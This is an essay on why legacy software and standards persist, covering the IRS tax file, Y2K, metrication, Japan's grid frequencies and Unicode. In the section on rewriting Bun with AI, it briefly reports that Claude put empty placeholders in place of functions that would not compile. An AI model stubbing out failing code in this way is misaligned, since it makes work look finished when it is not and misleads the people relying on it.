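Some programs have outlived several generations of the computers that run them, even though software costs almost nothing to copy and should be easier to replace than a street plan or a power station. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tracked 65 old systems since 2019, when agencies named them as most in need of modernising. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* reports that by February 2025 the agencies had finished 28, were working on 34 and had not started on three. Agencies chose these systems because they were troublesome, so the figures are weak evidence about software in general, but they include successes as well as failures.

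In July 2025 GAO picked out the 11 most pressing cases from a new list of 69 legacy systems. The 11 were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. The table gives the agencies' own figures for five of them.

| What the system does | Age, years | Age of oldest hardware, years | Yearly running cost | Cost of modernising | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
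| Manages defence contracts | 60 | 2 | $8.7m | $60–90m | $0.9–2.6m |
| Keeps business tax accounts | 59 | 1 | $331.8m | $549m | not calculated |
| Monitors radiation | 51 | 16 | $1.6m | $2.5m | $0.2m |
| Checks biometric identity | 30 | 13 | $156m | $630m | $24m |
| Controls dams and power plants | 23 | 23 | $2.3m | $6.7m | $0.75m |

Modernising these systems would pay for itself slowly, if at all. Lower running costs would take about 26 years to repay the cost of modernising the biometric system, and between 23 and 103 years for the defence system. The stronger reasons for replacing them, such as security, do not appear in a yearly budget. Seven of the 11 systems have known security weaknesses that can only be fixed by modernising them.

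### Why programs outlast their machines

Unlike durable equipment, a program can delay change indefinitely, because its owner can move it to new hardware. The business tax system is 59 years old, but its oldest hardware has been in use for only a year.

Owners keep moving the old program instead of writing a new one partly because its rules are undocumented. A payroll or tax program contains thousands of small decisions, such as how to round a figure or which debt a payment settles first. Programmers wrote many of these directly into the code, and few organisations kept their paper records up to date. After several decades the code may be the only complete record of the rules, so programmers writing a replacement have to reproduce rules that nobody can list.

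Data formats and the programs that depend on them cause a different problem, technical interrelatedness. Older systems often store records in fixed positions, so characters 21 to 26 might always hold a date. Every program that reads the file relies on those positions. Making one field longer moves everything after it, so all of those programs have to change together.

The people who understand the old system also retire. The developers and technical experts on the defence contract system are over 60 on average, and officials find it hard to recruit anyone who knows its programming languages. A plentiful supply of trained typists made it cheap to keep QWERTY. Here, the shrinking supply of programmers makes the old system more expensive to keep but also more expensive to replace, because only those programmers can explain what the replacement has to do.

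A government agency can take decades to replace its own system, even though it has the authority to switch and, unlike a firm choosing a keyboard, doesn't have to wait for competitors to do the same. The Defense Department announced in March 2000 that it would retire the contract system in October 2002. It missed that date and never funded a later plan from 2015.

### The American tax file

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has kept individual taxpayers' accounts in its Individual Master File since the 1960s. The system was written in COBOL, an early language for business computing, and assembly code, which is close to the basic instructions of a particular kind of computer. GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) reports that nearly all other IRS systems depend on this file, directly or indirectly. The agency began replacing it in 2009 and had spent $2 billion by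 September 2024. At that point it expected to finish in fiscal year 2028, and one important milestone had already slipped from 2014 to 2023.

In 2016 the IRS started rewriting the two most complex programs in Java, a modern language. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes how the IRS tested them. The agency ran the same data through the old and new programs and investigated every difference. Some differences came from mistakes in the Java code, and others from faults or inconsistencies in the old system, including some that had never affected its normal work. The IRS left certain differences in place after checking that they would not disrupt other systems.

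The IRS had planned to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before running the old and new systems side by side. When it was clear the agency would miss this target, its chief information officer approved starting the side-by-side trial in April 2024 anyway. Staff then had to fix defects while running the new system and keep the old one ready in case the new one failed. The trial also left out the busiest part of the tax season. The IRS estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million.

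By this stage translating the code was no longer the main obstacle. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024) reported in May that the converted code was already in testing. John Koskinen, a former commissioner, compared the work to trying to "fix your plane while in flight". Nextgov/FCW's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024) reported that the agency decided in September to use the old system for one more tax season so that it could test more unusual cases. In March 2025 the IRS paused all 23 of its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities, and it later drafted nine initiatives to replace them.

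The IRS has also lost some of the capacity it would need to finish. Kiplinger's *IRS Has No Set Plan to Replace Old Tech* reports that the agency closed the office responsible for retiring old technology. In August 2026 MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported a further GAO finding that the loss of experienced staff had delayed updates to the systems that process paper returns. The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* shows that the agency is still planning how to modernise another old system, which more than 60,000 employees use every day.

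### Two digits for the year

The best-known repair of old software, for the year 2000 problem, had a fixed deadline. Programmers in the 1960s commonly stored a year as two digits, writing 65 for 1965, which saved space on punched cards and in expensive computer memory. For a record with three dates, this saved six of a card's 80 columns, or 7.5 percent. A dollar saved in 1970 and invested at 7 percent would have grown to about $7.60 by 2000, so the saving could easily have been worth a large repair bill later.

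Few programmers expected two-digit years to become so expensive to fix. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself and had never imagined they would last more than a few years. The computer scientist Bob Bemer had warned about the problem in print as early as 1971. But new programs had to read old files, and organisations exchanged data in the same short format, so the two-digit year kept spreading long after storage had become cheap.

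In 2000, a program that used two-digit years would subtract 65 from 00 and calculate that someone born in 1965 was −65 years old. Some systems failed before then. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

Programmers had two main ways to repair a date. They could expand the year to four digits, which was a lasting fix but required changing the stored data and every program that read it. Or they could use "windowing", which left the data alone and added a rule for guessing the century. The table shows a rule that assigns 00–19 to the 2000s and all other two-digit years to the 1900s.

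| Stored year | 65 | 99 | 00 | 19 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program reads it as | 1965 | 1999 | 2000 | 2019 | 1920 | 1925 |

Windowing was cheaper because each organisation could repair its own programs without changing the files it shared with others. It also set a new deadline, since a program that read only 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 would treat 2020 as 1920. On 1 January 2020, unpatched copies of Splunk, which searches computer logs, stopped recognising two-digit years because they accepted none above 19. The company dates from 2003, so its developers had put the old limit into new software. The window can move forward every year, but it still covers only a hundred years, so the program cannot tell a patient born in 1920 from one born in 2020.

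The consultancy Gartner forecast that repairing the Year 2000 bug would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending at about $100 billion, including roughly $8.5 billion by the federal government. These totals are uncertain because many companies took the opportunity to buy new systems they wanted anyway.

The fixed date removed the usual reasons to wait. An organisation's own systems would fail if it did nothing, so repairs were worthwhile whatever its competitors did. Congress passed a law in 1998 that made it safer for companies to share information about faults, and Koskinen, who later ran the IRS, coordinated the federal effort. But a deadline also favours the quickest solution, and the repairs that got the dates working by January 2000 left the tax file and many other old systems in place.

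### Whether the repair was necessary

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The United States lost access to data from some spy satellites for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never great.

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted. Countries that had started late and spent little, such as Italy, had few serious problems, and so did the many small American businesses that had done nothing. He thought most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who had worked on the repair, responded to such arguments by saying that testing had found many real faults. Countries that spent less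 also relied less on computers, and they received corrected software from suppliers whose larger customers had already paid for the work.

Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that the last part of the spending achieved little, but it cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. A shop with one computer could reasonably wait for failures, but waiting would have been reckless for a bank or tax authority, where hundreds of connected programs might have failed in the same week. Repairing the large systems was probably worth the cost, though much of the checking elsewhere probably was not.

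### How much COBOL is in use

Much of the code that needed repair was in COBOL, and articles on old software often state that 220 billion lines of it are still in use. Many of them take the figure from a graphic that Reuters published in 2017. The figure is close to a 1997 estimate by Gartner, which put the total at about 200 billion lines, growing by 5 billion a year. Four years of that growth would bring the total to 220 billion, although nobody has shown that the later figure arose this way.

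In 2022 Micro Focus, a company that sells COBOL tools, extrapolated from a survey to estimate that there were 775 billion to 850 billion lines of COBOL code. Published estimates differ almost fourfold, too much to be treated as measurements. Nobody can count the lines because companies keep their code private, and even a full count would include copies and programs that no one runs.

GAO's lists are stronger evidence because they cover specific systems. About 30 of the 69 systems that agencies named in 2025 used languages the agencies considered outdated, though not always COBOL. This shows that important government systems still use old languages, but it does not show how much of the world's business depends on them.

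### Translating code with AI

Conventional rewrites tend to overrun because the old program keeps changing while programmers work on the new one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a project that should take nine months can take more than two years because the team also has to copy each new feature. If AI can translate a program in days, the owner can stop adding features until the work is done.

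*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner replaced the code of Bun, a widely used tool he created for running JavaScript programs. He had written it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and Bun suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many of these errors automatically. In May 2026 he used Anthropic's Claude to move all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

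At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Some translated files, while others saw only the changes and looked for mistakes in them. The first complete version did not run, and correcting its structure exposed about 16,000 errors. At one stage Claude put empty placeholders in place of functions that would not compile, so Sumner had to change its instructions. He accepted the translation once it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

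Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. Part of his account has independent support. The programmer Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found that it contained the Rust version of Bun. In mid-July, however, Bun's developers had released that version only for early testing, except where it was built into other products.

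The tests also missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all of which his team has since fixed. One came from a line of code that looked almost the same in Zig and Rust. The line carried out a necessary step inside a check that always ran in Zig but ran only during development in Rust, so the finished product skipped the step and a feature broke.

### From translated code to a working institution

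Bun was an unusually good candidate for this method. Its creator was available to answer questions, and its tests did not depend on the language he was replacing. Few old government systems have either advantage. The IRS had to check a translation of the tax file by comparing the new system's results with the old one's, and it was still doing so eight years after the project began. AI might write more tests, but someone still has to decide whether an odd result is a mistake or follows from a rule.

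Early work on COBOL has been more cautious. The Defense Department began a small trial of automatic translation for its contract system after a September 2024 study recommended it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Morgan Stanley was using an AI tool to turn old code into plain-English descriptions, from which its developers wrote new programs. This directly addresses the problem of undocumented rules, and the bank estimated that the tool had saved 280,000 hours of work on 9 million lines. In March 2025, *Wired* reported a far more ambitious plan to move the Social Security Administration's systems off COBOL within months. The agency had told GAO a month earlier that modernising just one critical system would take at least two more years.

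Even a tested program can fail when an institution starts using it. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved about 5 million customers to a new system in a single weekend, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that TSB had run important tests on only one of its two data centres. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried to replace its health records system four times since 2001. It abandoned the first three attempts over planning, cost and delays. It paused the fourth in 2023, after installing the new system at five medical centres, because doctors and patients reported that it did not meet their needs. Faster code translation would not have solved that problem or prevented the IRS from pausing its own programme when its priorities changed.

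## Stalled conversions in American measures and Japan's electrical grid

The owner of an old program can replace it without asking strangers to change anything, but a country that changes its units of measurement or the frequency of its electricity needs millions of households and firms to change tools, scales or motors at about the same time. The United States has started to go metric several times and stopped partway. Japan has had two electrical frequencies since the 1890s. Other places made similar changes in about ten years or less.

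### American decisions about the metric system

Congress made metric units legal in 1866, and in 1893 the federal government defined the yard and the pound by the metre and the kilogram. The National Institute of Standards and Technology still defines American units by metric ones, and an inch is exactly 25.4 millimetres. The country has had metric standards for more than 130 years, but most Americans rarely use metric units.

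President Ford signed the Metric Conversion Act in 1975. According to the US Metric Association's *The United States Metric Board (USMB)*, the law created a 17-member board to coordinate a voluntary conversion. The law set no deadline. The Metric Maven's *The Metric Hearings of 1975*, a blog post by an advocate of metric units, describes trade unions' objections to the cost of new tools. The congressional committee responsible for the bill wanted the market to determine whether and when each industry converted.

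The public largely ignored the U.S. Metric Board. In 1981 the board told Congress that it had no clear mandate to bring about national conversion, and the Reagan administration closed it in the autumn of 1982. According to NIST, companies and public bodies then slowed their own conversions because the closure made them doubt that the country would ever finish.

In 1988 Congress tried again, this time through federal purchasing. It declared metric the preferred system for trade and told federal agencies to adopt it by the end of fiscal year 1992, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered them to carry this out. But the U.S. Code exempts any use of metric units that is likely to cause American firms significant cost or loss of markets, and almost any firm that would have to retool can claim a significant cost. In 1996 Congress limited agencies' power to require concrete blocks and light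 fittings in round metric sizes.

### Why voluntary conversion stalled

Suppose converting to metric today would cost a workshop $20,000 in new tools, while waiting to buy metric tools until the old ones wear out would cost only $5,000 extra. Converting would save the workshop $2,000 a year, but only after its suppliers and customers have also converted, and until then it would have to keep both sets of tools. The workshop does best to wait, and so do its suppliers and customers. If the government sets a conversion date ten years away, they can all replace worn-out tools with metric ones by then.

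Metric units took hold in American markets where someone could set a date for the change or where firms gained by changing alone. Metric Views' *150 years of legal metric usage in the USA* (2016) records that in 1980 the federal agency regulating alcohol required distillers to use six standard metric bottle sizes. Distillers buy new bottles all the time, so they had little invested in the old sizes, and none had to worry that competitors would keep them. Drinkers hardly noticed, since the usual bottle shrank from a fifth of a gallon, or 757 millilitres, to 750. American carmakers converted voluntarily because they wanted to use the same parts in factories abroad.

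Builders have less to gain from converting to metric units. New walls have to fit the boards, doors and pipes in existing houses, and few builders sell to other countries. The large American domestic market further weakens the incentive to convert, because a firm can do well without any customers who use metric units.

### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

Most of the cost of using two systems comes from small conversions and duplicate tools that nobody adds up. The best-documented large loss is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which fired small thrusters during its flight to counter the spin that built up in its stabilising wheels. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) needed to know how hard the thrusters had pushed. Software from Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, supplied the figures.

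The specification called for newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the software gave pound-seconds. A pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the thrusters' effect by that factor, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), quoted in *Mars orbiter failure*. In September 1999 the craft approached Mars at a height of about 57 kilometres instead of the planned 226, too deep in the atmosphere to survive. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* valued the orbiter at $125 million.

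The mixed units caused the error, but better checking could have caught it. SpaceNews reported that the investigators named eight contributing factors, including a failure to test the navigation software from end to end. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, JPL's director, Edward Stone, also blamed the laboratory's inability to recognise and correct a simple mistake.

Even after this loss, NASA decided against converting the drawings, software and documents for its planned successor to the space shuttle to metric units. *New Scientist* reported in 2009 that NASA had estimated the conversion would cost $370 million, about three times the value of the orbiter.

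### Australia's schedule

Australia was almost entirely non-metric when Prime Minister John Gorton announced in January 1970 that it would convert. In 1968, a Senate committee had recommended the change after questioning 141 witnesses. A Metric Conversion Board worked with each industry to choose dates, and road signs across the country changed in July 1974. The board judged that the country was over 90 percent metric by 1981, according to an extract from its final report in the UK Metric Association's *Australian experience*.

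Australia's Metric Conversion Board spent A$5.955 million over 11 years, according to the official report *Metrication in Australia*, as quoted on the *METRICSUCKS.COM Message Board*. The federal government gave the states another A$10 million, bringing the total to little more than A$1 for each Australian. Nobody counted what companies spent, which was probably far more, so these figures don't show that the conversion was cheap.

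Legal compulsion does not fully explain why metric conversion succeeded in Australia but stalled in the United States. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on the Container Method of Handling Cargoes* points out that Australia never made metric compulsory, and that people can still order a pint of beer. But the government controlled road signs and schools, and firms in each industry knew when the others would change. Britain announced its conversion in 1965, five years before Australia, and has still not finished. The UK Metric Association's *Comparison with Australia* attributes the delay to weaker planning. The association campaigns for metric units, but the two countries started with the same measures and similar laws, which supports its explanation.

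Australia also had advantages that the United States could not have gained by setting a schedule. It had about 13 million people and depended heavily on foreign trade, and Britain, New Zealand and Canada were converting at around the same time.

### Japan's two frequencies

In the 1890s Tokyo's electricity company bought German generators that ran at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second, while Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60. Neighbouring utilities adopted the frequency of whichever city was closer, and the two networks met in the middle of the country. Eastern Japan still uses 50 hertz and western Japan 60.

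Engineers cannot simply run a cable between the two grids. If the grids start in step, then after a twentieth of a second the eastern grid has completed two and a half cycles and the western grid three, so they are pushing current in opposite directions. A twentieth of a second later they are back in step. A direct connection would send enormous currents between the grids, and safety switches would cut it almost at once.

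A converter station gets around this by turning the power into direct current, which has no frequency, and then into alternating current at the other frequency. It is a gateway, a device that lets incompatible systems work together. Its equipment, which is expensive, limits how much power it can carry.

When the earthquake and tsunami struck on 11 March 2011, the converters between eastern and western Japan could carry about 1 gigawatt (GW). Three days later, Tokyo Electric Power expected demand of about 41 GW but could supply about 31 GW. The converters could cover at most a tenth of the gap. The company cut power to districts in turn for two weeks, and that summer the government legally limited how much electricity large customers could use.

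In March 2009, the grid planners' council, ESCJ, had already advised adding 0.3 GW of capacity. ESCJ's *Recommendation on Reinforcing the Tokyo–Chubu Interconnection* (2013) called for adding 0.9 GW to the existing 1.2 GW, on the grounds that such disasters are rare but do great damage. Japan reached this total of 2.1 GW in March 2021. Its economy ministry, METI, expects capacity to reach 3.0 GW during fiscal year 2027, which ends in March 2028. A 2020 law spreads the cost of such links over customers nationwide.

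Even three gigawatts would have covered less than a third of the shortage in March 2011. A single frequency would not have solved the problem either without more power lines. The northern island of Hokkaido and the north-east of Honshu, the main island, both use 50 hertz, yet the link between them could carry only 0.6 gigawatts until 2019, according to METI's figures.

### What unifying Japan's grid would cost

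*Grid frequency and the balancing market*, by the Japanese energy company Tensor Energy, explains that both systems were too large to convert by the time anyone considered unifying the frequencies. Homes would be the easier part of a conversion today, because phone chargers, computers and many newer appliances turn the supply into direct current anyway, and manufacturers have long sold appliances that work throughout Japan.

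Power stations are harder to change. A typical steam turbine turns 50 times a second on the eastern grid and would have to turn 60 times a second on the western one. The force pulling outward on its blades rises with the square of the speed, so turning it 20 percent faster would increase the force by 44 percent, and the owner would have to rebuild or replace the turbine.

Japanese discussions often put the cost of converting to a single frequency at about 10 trillion yen for the power companies' equipment, a rough figure that leaves out factories and homes. In 2016, planners expected the increase in converter capacity from 2.1 to 3.0 GW to cost roughly 175 billion yen, less than a fiftieth as much. The national grid coordinator, OCCTO, has since found that the plan in its *Long-Term Policy for the Cross-Regional Network*, which keeps both frequencies and invests about 7 trillion yen in the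 whole network, could more than pay for itself.

### Grids that converted

Southern California's 50-hertz grid also began with a choice in the 1890s. In 1893 General Electric was installing a generator near Redlands to power an ice factory. Gizmodo's *Before 1948, LA's Power Grid Was Incompatible* describes how the engineer, Louis Bell, chose 50 hertz, the frequency the company's European affiliate preferred. General Electric switched to 60 hertz a year later, but by then other local equipment had to match Bell's generator. For the next half-century, electric clocks brought from New York lost ten minutes an hour in the region.

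The city of Los Angeles converted in 1936 so it could take power from the Hoover Dam. Southern California Edison, the private company that supplied most of the surrounding region, followed after the Second World War, and Ontario converted from 25 hertz between 1949 and 1959. Invention & Technology is the source for the city, and Gizmodo for Edison. Ontario's conversion cost a total of C$352 million according to Library and Archives Canada's *Ontario Hydro*, or C$400 million according to Leaside Life, a local newspaper.

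| | Los Angeles city | Southern California Edison | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 1936 | 1948 | 1959 |
| Change, hertz | 50 to 60 | 50 to 60 | 25 to 60 |
| Customers | 285,000 | 765,000 | over 1 million |
| Total cost | $3.25m (budget) | $34.4m | C$352–400m |
| Cost per customer | $11 | $45 | about C$350–400 |

Edison spent more than a third of a year's revenue on the conversion. It converted its territory in nine stages, set up depots where people could bring in their clocks, and handled 475,000 clocks and 58,000 refrigerators. Kroneberg, Johnson and colleagues (1948), who described the work while it was under way, noted that many items needed little or no change.

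Ontario had a much harder job. At 60 hertz, a simple motor built for 25 hertz would tend to run 2.4 times as fast, while one built for 50 hertz runs only a fifth faster. Workers in Ontario altered or replaced nearly seven million pieces of equipment, about seven for each address, compared with little more than one per customer for Edison's clocks, refrigerators and light fittings.

The power companies paid for most of this at first. Los Angeles set aside half its budget for customers' equipment. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 42705* (1949) explains that Edison had to pay the reasonable cost of adapting customers' equipment, but not of improving it. Customers could do the work themselves and claim an allowance. A water company with many pumps to convert complained that its $19,632.50 allowance was too low. According to the Commission's *Decision No. 40484* (1947),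 Anaheim, which bought its power from Edison, agreed to share most of a $158,000 bill with the company and recovered its part through a surcharge.

Ontario Hydro organised and financed its conversion. It was publicly owned and had no shareholders to bear the cost, so customers presumably paid through their bills. Workers replaced one Stratford household's broken record player with a new one, the family's son recalls in Streets of Stratford's *Hydro Conversion from 25 HZ to 60 Hz in the 40s*. Spreading the cost across all customers gave individual households little reason to resist.

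### Does a large installed base prevent conversion?

These cases partly support the idea that a country can afford to convert only while its installed base, the equipment and skills already committed to the old standard, is small. Edison converted 12 years after Los Angeles and paid four times as much per customer, or a little over twice as much after inflation. Differences in their customers may explain some of the gap, and the Los Angeles figure is a budgeted amount, not a record of actual spending.

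But the United States did not convert in 1866, even though its installed base of machines and factories was far smaller then. Ontario did convert, despite having a large installed base and spending several times as much per customer as Edison. A bigger system has more equipment to change but also more customers to share the bill.

The size of the neighbouring network seems to matter at least as much. Southern California and Ontario were surrounded by a much larger 60-hertz market, so it was obvious who should change, and customers could expect cheaper and more varied equipment afterwards. Japan's two halves are closer in size, and whichever one converted would pay most of the cost, while both would benefit from a single grid. Americans have such a large domestic market that going metric offers them less than it offered Australians.

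Switching standards also becomes cheaper as equipment ages. Large mining companies in northern Ontario refused to convert to 60 hertz in the 1950s because they had invested heavily in 25-hertz machinery. When Ontario Hydro proposed finishing the conversion decades later, most of that machinery was over 50 years old and nearly worn out. The Northern Miner's *Ontario Hydro plans 60-cycle conversion* still put the cost at up to C$200 million, even though the conversion directly affected only a handful of companies.

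### Converters and dual labels

A partial solution can delay conversion by removing the most urgent reason for it, but one in Southern California left a strong reason in place. Water and Power Associates' *Mystery History Answers (April, 2015)* (2015) describes a machine that linked Los Angeles's new 60-hertz system to Edison's 50-hertz one from 1936, using two large motors on one shaft, one wound for each frequency. The machine could exchange power between the grids, but it could not help a factory that was struggling to find 50-hertz equipment, so Edison still converted.

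In Japan, appliances that work on both frequencies have largely removed that second problem, and the converters deal with much of the first. The main remaining risk is a shortage on one side that the other could relieve. Judging by the rough costs available, adding converters looks like a cheaper way to reduce that risk than unifying the frequencies. Converters also reduce the pressure to unify, but there is little sign that this is a mistake, since nobody has shown that the two frequencies are a remediable inefficiency.

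The American case is harder to judge because nobody has a reliable total for the cost of either converting or continuing to use two systems. Most packaged food is labeled in both grams and ounces, so shoppers can manage without learning metric units and have little reason to ask for a change. Using both systems is riskier for engineers. A frequency converter works automatically, but people exchanging figures between the two systems have to notice which units they are using, which the orbiter's navigators failed to do.

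## Character encodings from ASCII to Unicode

Almost all websites now store text in a Unicode encoding that barely existed in the early 1990s, although no government set a date for the change. A character encoding is an agreed table that gives each character a number so that computers can store it. Anyone who opens a file with the wrong table sees the wrong characters. From the late 1960s, many computer makers built their tables around ASCII, the American Standard Code for Information Interchange, whose only letters are unaccented Latin ones. Unicode, which has largely replaced ASCII, covers nearly every writing system in use and contains ASCII unchanged.

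### Seven bits for English

Bob Bemer, the computer scientist who later warned about two-digit years, proposed a common American code in 1961. The American Standards Association published the first version of this code, ASCII, in 1963 and one with lower-case letters in 1967. Its committee considered eight bits per character but chose seven to avoid transmitting an extra bit with every character. Seven bits allow 2⁷ = 128 codes. Of these, 33 control machines such as teleprinters, and the other 95 represent the space, the digits, punctuation and the unaccented English alphabet.

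*ASCII format for Network Interchange* (Cerf, 1969) suggested that computers on the network that grew into the internet send each seven-bit ASCII code in an eight-bit byte, with the first bit always 0 as padding. The paper reproduced the ASCII standard, which warned against using symbols such as @, [ and } between countries without checking that both sides agreed on them.

Other countries needed some of ASCII's positions for their own letters, so the international version left 12 open for national use. LMU Munich's *Legacy Character Set* counts more than 25 national variants, each covering one language. The German variant gave ö the number that American ASCII used for the vertical bar. *Good ole' ASCII* shows how "schöne Grüße" (kind regards) became "sch|ne Gr}~e" on an American screen. Programmers whose screens used a national variant saw accented letters in place of the brackets and braces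 in their code.

Character encodings also caused problems with people's names. In a 1991 discussion of these variants, *ISO 646 alternate representation*, the Danish participant Keld Jørn Simonsen appears as "Keld J|rn Simonsen". James (2015) wrote to a mailing list for historians of computing that the Finnish activist Mikael Böök was unusually hard to search for because of ASCII.

Manufacturers later used the eighth bit to add another 128 characters, but they assigned different characters to the new positions. The number that stood for å on an Apple Macintosh stood for Œ in Western versions of Windows. This is probably how the Swedish region of Skåne became "SkŒne" in a crime novel discussed on a page from the Stanford Humanities Center.

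Internet domain names still pass through ASCII. The system that looks up addresses was built for unaccented letters, digits and hyphens, so since 2003 browsers have translated other names into that form. When someone types münchen.de, the browser requests xn--mnchen-3ya.de. The translation is a gateway that works well enough for the older system to stay in place.

### How UTF-8 let users move one at a time

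Engineers at Xerox and Apple began work on Unicode in the late 1980s, and the first version came out in 1991. Unicode gives every character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal (base 16) digits. The first 128 code points stand for the same characters as in ASCII.

Unicode's designers at first expected software to store each character in two bytes. "A" would be 00 41 instead of 41, and many older programs could not have read even plain English, because they treat a zero byte as the end of the text. People who exchanged files would have had to switch together. In 1992 Ken Thompson and Rob Pike of Bell Labs designed UTF-8, which stores the same code points in one to four bytes and avoids this problem.

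| Character | Code point | Code point in binary | UTF-8 bytes in binary | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | U+0041 | 1000001 | 01000001 | 41 |
| é | U+00E9 | 00011 101001 | 11000011 10101001 | C3 A9 |
| क (Hindi "ka") | U+0915 | 0000 100100 010101 | 11100000 10100100 10010101 | E0 A4 95 |

In UTF-8, the first few bits of a character show how many bytes it has. A byte starting with 0 is a whole character, 110 starts a two-byte character, and 1110 starts a three-byte one. Each following byte starts with 10, and the remaining bits across all the bytes hold the code point. For क, the last twelve bits of the code point split into 100100 and 010101. Putting 10 in front of each gives the bytes A4 and 95 in hexadecimal.

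ASCII bytes all start with a 0 bit, so every ASCII file is already a valid UTF-8 file. A company could move to UTF-8 without converting its old English files, and customers with old software could still read the new ones. This backward compatibility made a coordinated switch unnecessary. Users of other scripts benefited less. India's eight-bit standard stored क in one byte, so Hindi users had to convert their files, and the converted files were nearly three times as large.

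*Who uses Unicode?*, from W3C, the web's main standards body, reports that about 80 percent of the pages in a Google sample used UTF-8 in January 2012, including 16 percent that were plain ASCII. It also cites surveys of websites that put UTF-8 at 86 percent in 2016 and 97.9 percent in 2023. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of character encodings for websites* (2026) puts it at 99.0 percent of sites with a known encoding as of 31 August 2026.

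Some of UTF-8's early growth required no text conversion. A reader commenting on W3C's *utf-8 Growth On The Web* pointed out that the combined share of ASCII and UTF-8 had hardly changed in seven years. Many site owners had probably just updated a default setting, and their English pages contained the same bytes as before.

### Myanmar's switch from Zawgyi

Myanmar found the switch to Unicode much harder because its old system conflicted with the new one. Zawgyi, a font for Burmese, spread in the late 2000s, when few devices displayed Burmese properly in Unicode. It used the code points Unicode had reserved for Myanmar's scripts but gave many of them different shapes. A sentence typed in one system was therefore gibberish in the other, and nothing in the file showed which system the writer had used.

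Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018) reports that over 90 percent of phones in the country used Zawgyi in August 2018. *Integrating autoconversion*, a Facebook engineering post from September 2019, describes the problems this caused. Publishers often put both Zawgyi and Unicode versions in a single post. Searches missed words because people could store the same letters in different orders that looked identical. Zawgyi also had no way to type minority languages such as Shan and Mon. Facebook added that the mix of encodings made hate speech harder to detect, though it was under heavy criticism for its moderation in Myanmar and had reason to stress a technical cause.

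Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate* (2019) reports that government ministries had switched from Zawgyi to Unicode by April 2019, ahead of a national switch on 1 October. Experts quoted in Inquirer's *Code War* (2019) expected "chaos". The national change only began on that date. At the end of October, a popular keyboard app still had 8.5 million users on Zawgyi and just over 1 million on Unicode. Its developer predicted in Myanmar Times' *Myanmar switch to Unicode to take two years* (2019) that the country would need at least two years. Many phone apps supported only Zawgyi, and Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* reports that page-design software did not yet handle Burmese Unicode well.

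Facebook built a converter so that people could read each other's posts in the meantime. It had to guess each post's encoding, using a model trained on posts whose encoding was known, and short messages gave the model little text to work with. The app detected which encoding a phone used by measuring the width of a short test string, because some sequences merge into one character in one encoding but stay separate in the other.

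Like Japan's frequency converters, Facebook's converter could prolong the use of two systems. But it also made it easier to switch early, because someone who moved to Unicode could still read posts from friends who had not.

### Han unification and permanent codes

Unicode's most disputed decision is Han unification. Many of the characters that Chinese, Japanese and Korean writers share have slightly different forms in each country, and Unicode usually gives these forms a single code point and leaves the difference to the font. For example, 直 ("straight") has an L-shaped stroke at the lower left in Japan but not in mainland China.

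Critics in Japan and elsewhere objected that plain text no longer records which form of a character the writer meant. A Japanese reader whose phone uses a Chinese font sees characters that look foreign or wrong, and a text that compares Japanese and Chinese needs special formatting. Some families regard a rare form of a character as part of their name. The critics also resented the leading role of American companies and noted that Latin A and Cyrillic А have separate code points even though they look identical.

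The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, replies that it encodes characters, not shapes, and that Asian national standards had already merged many such variants. Specialists from the countries concerned worked on the list. If a source standard had separate codes for two forms, Unicode kept them separate so that text could be converted to Unicode and back without loss. Latin and Cyrillic are different scripts, and the older standards had kept them separate. Unicode later added invisible codes that request a particular form of a character, which helps with names.

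The essay *Unreasonable Characters* questions whether a character can be separated from its written form. Readers usually recognise these characters in either form, which strongly supports Unicode's reply that they are the same characters. Its reply about plain text is weaker, because the invisible codes work only where software and fonts support them.

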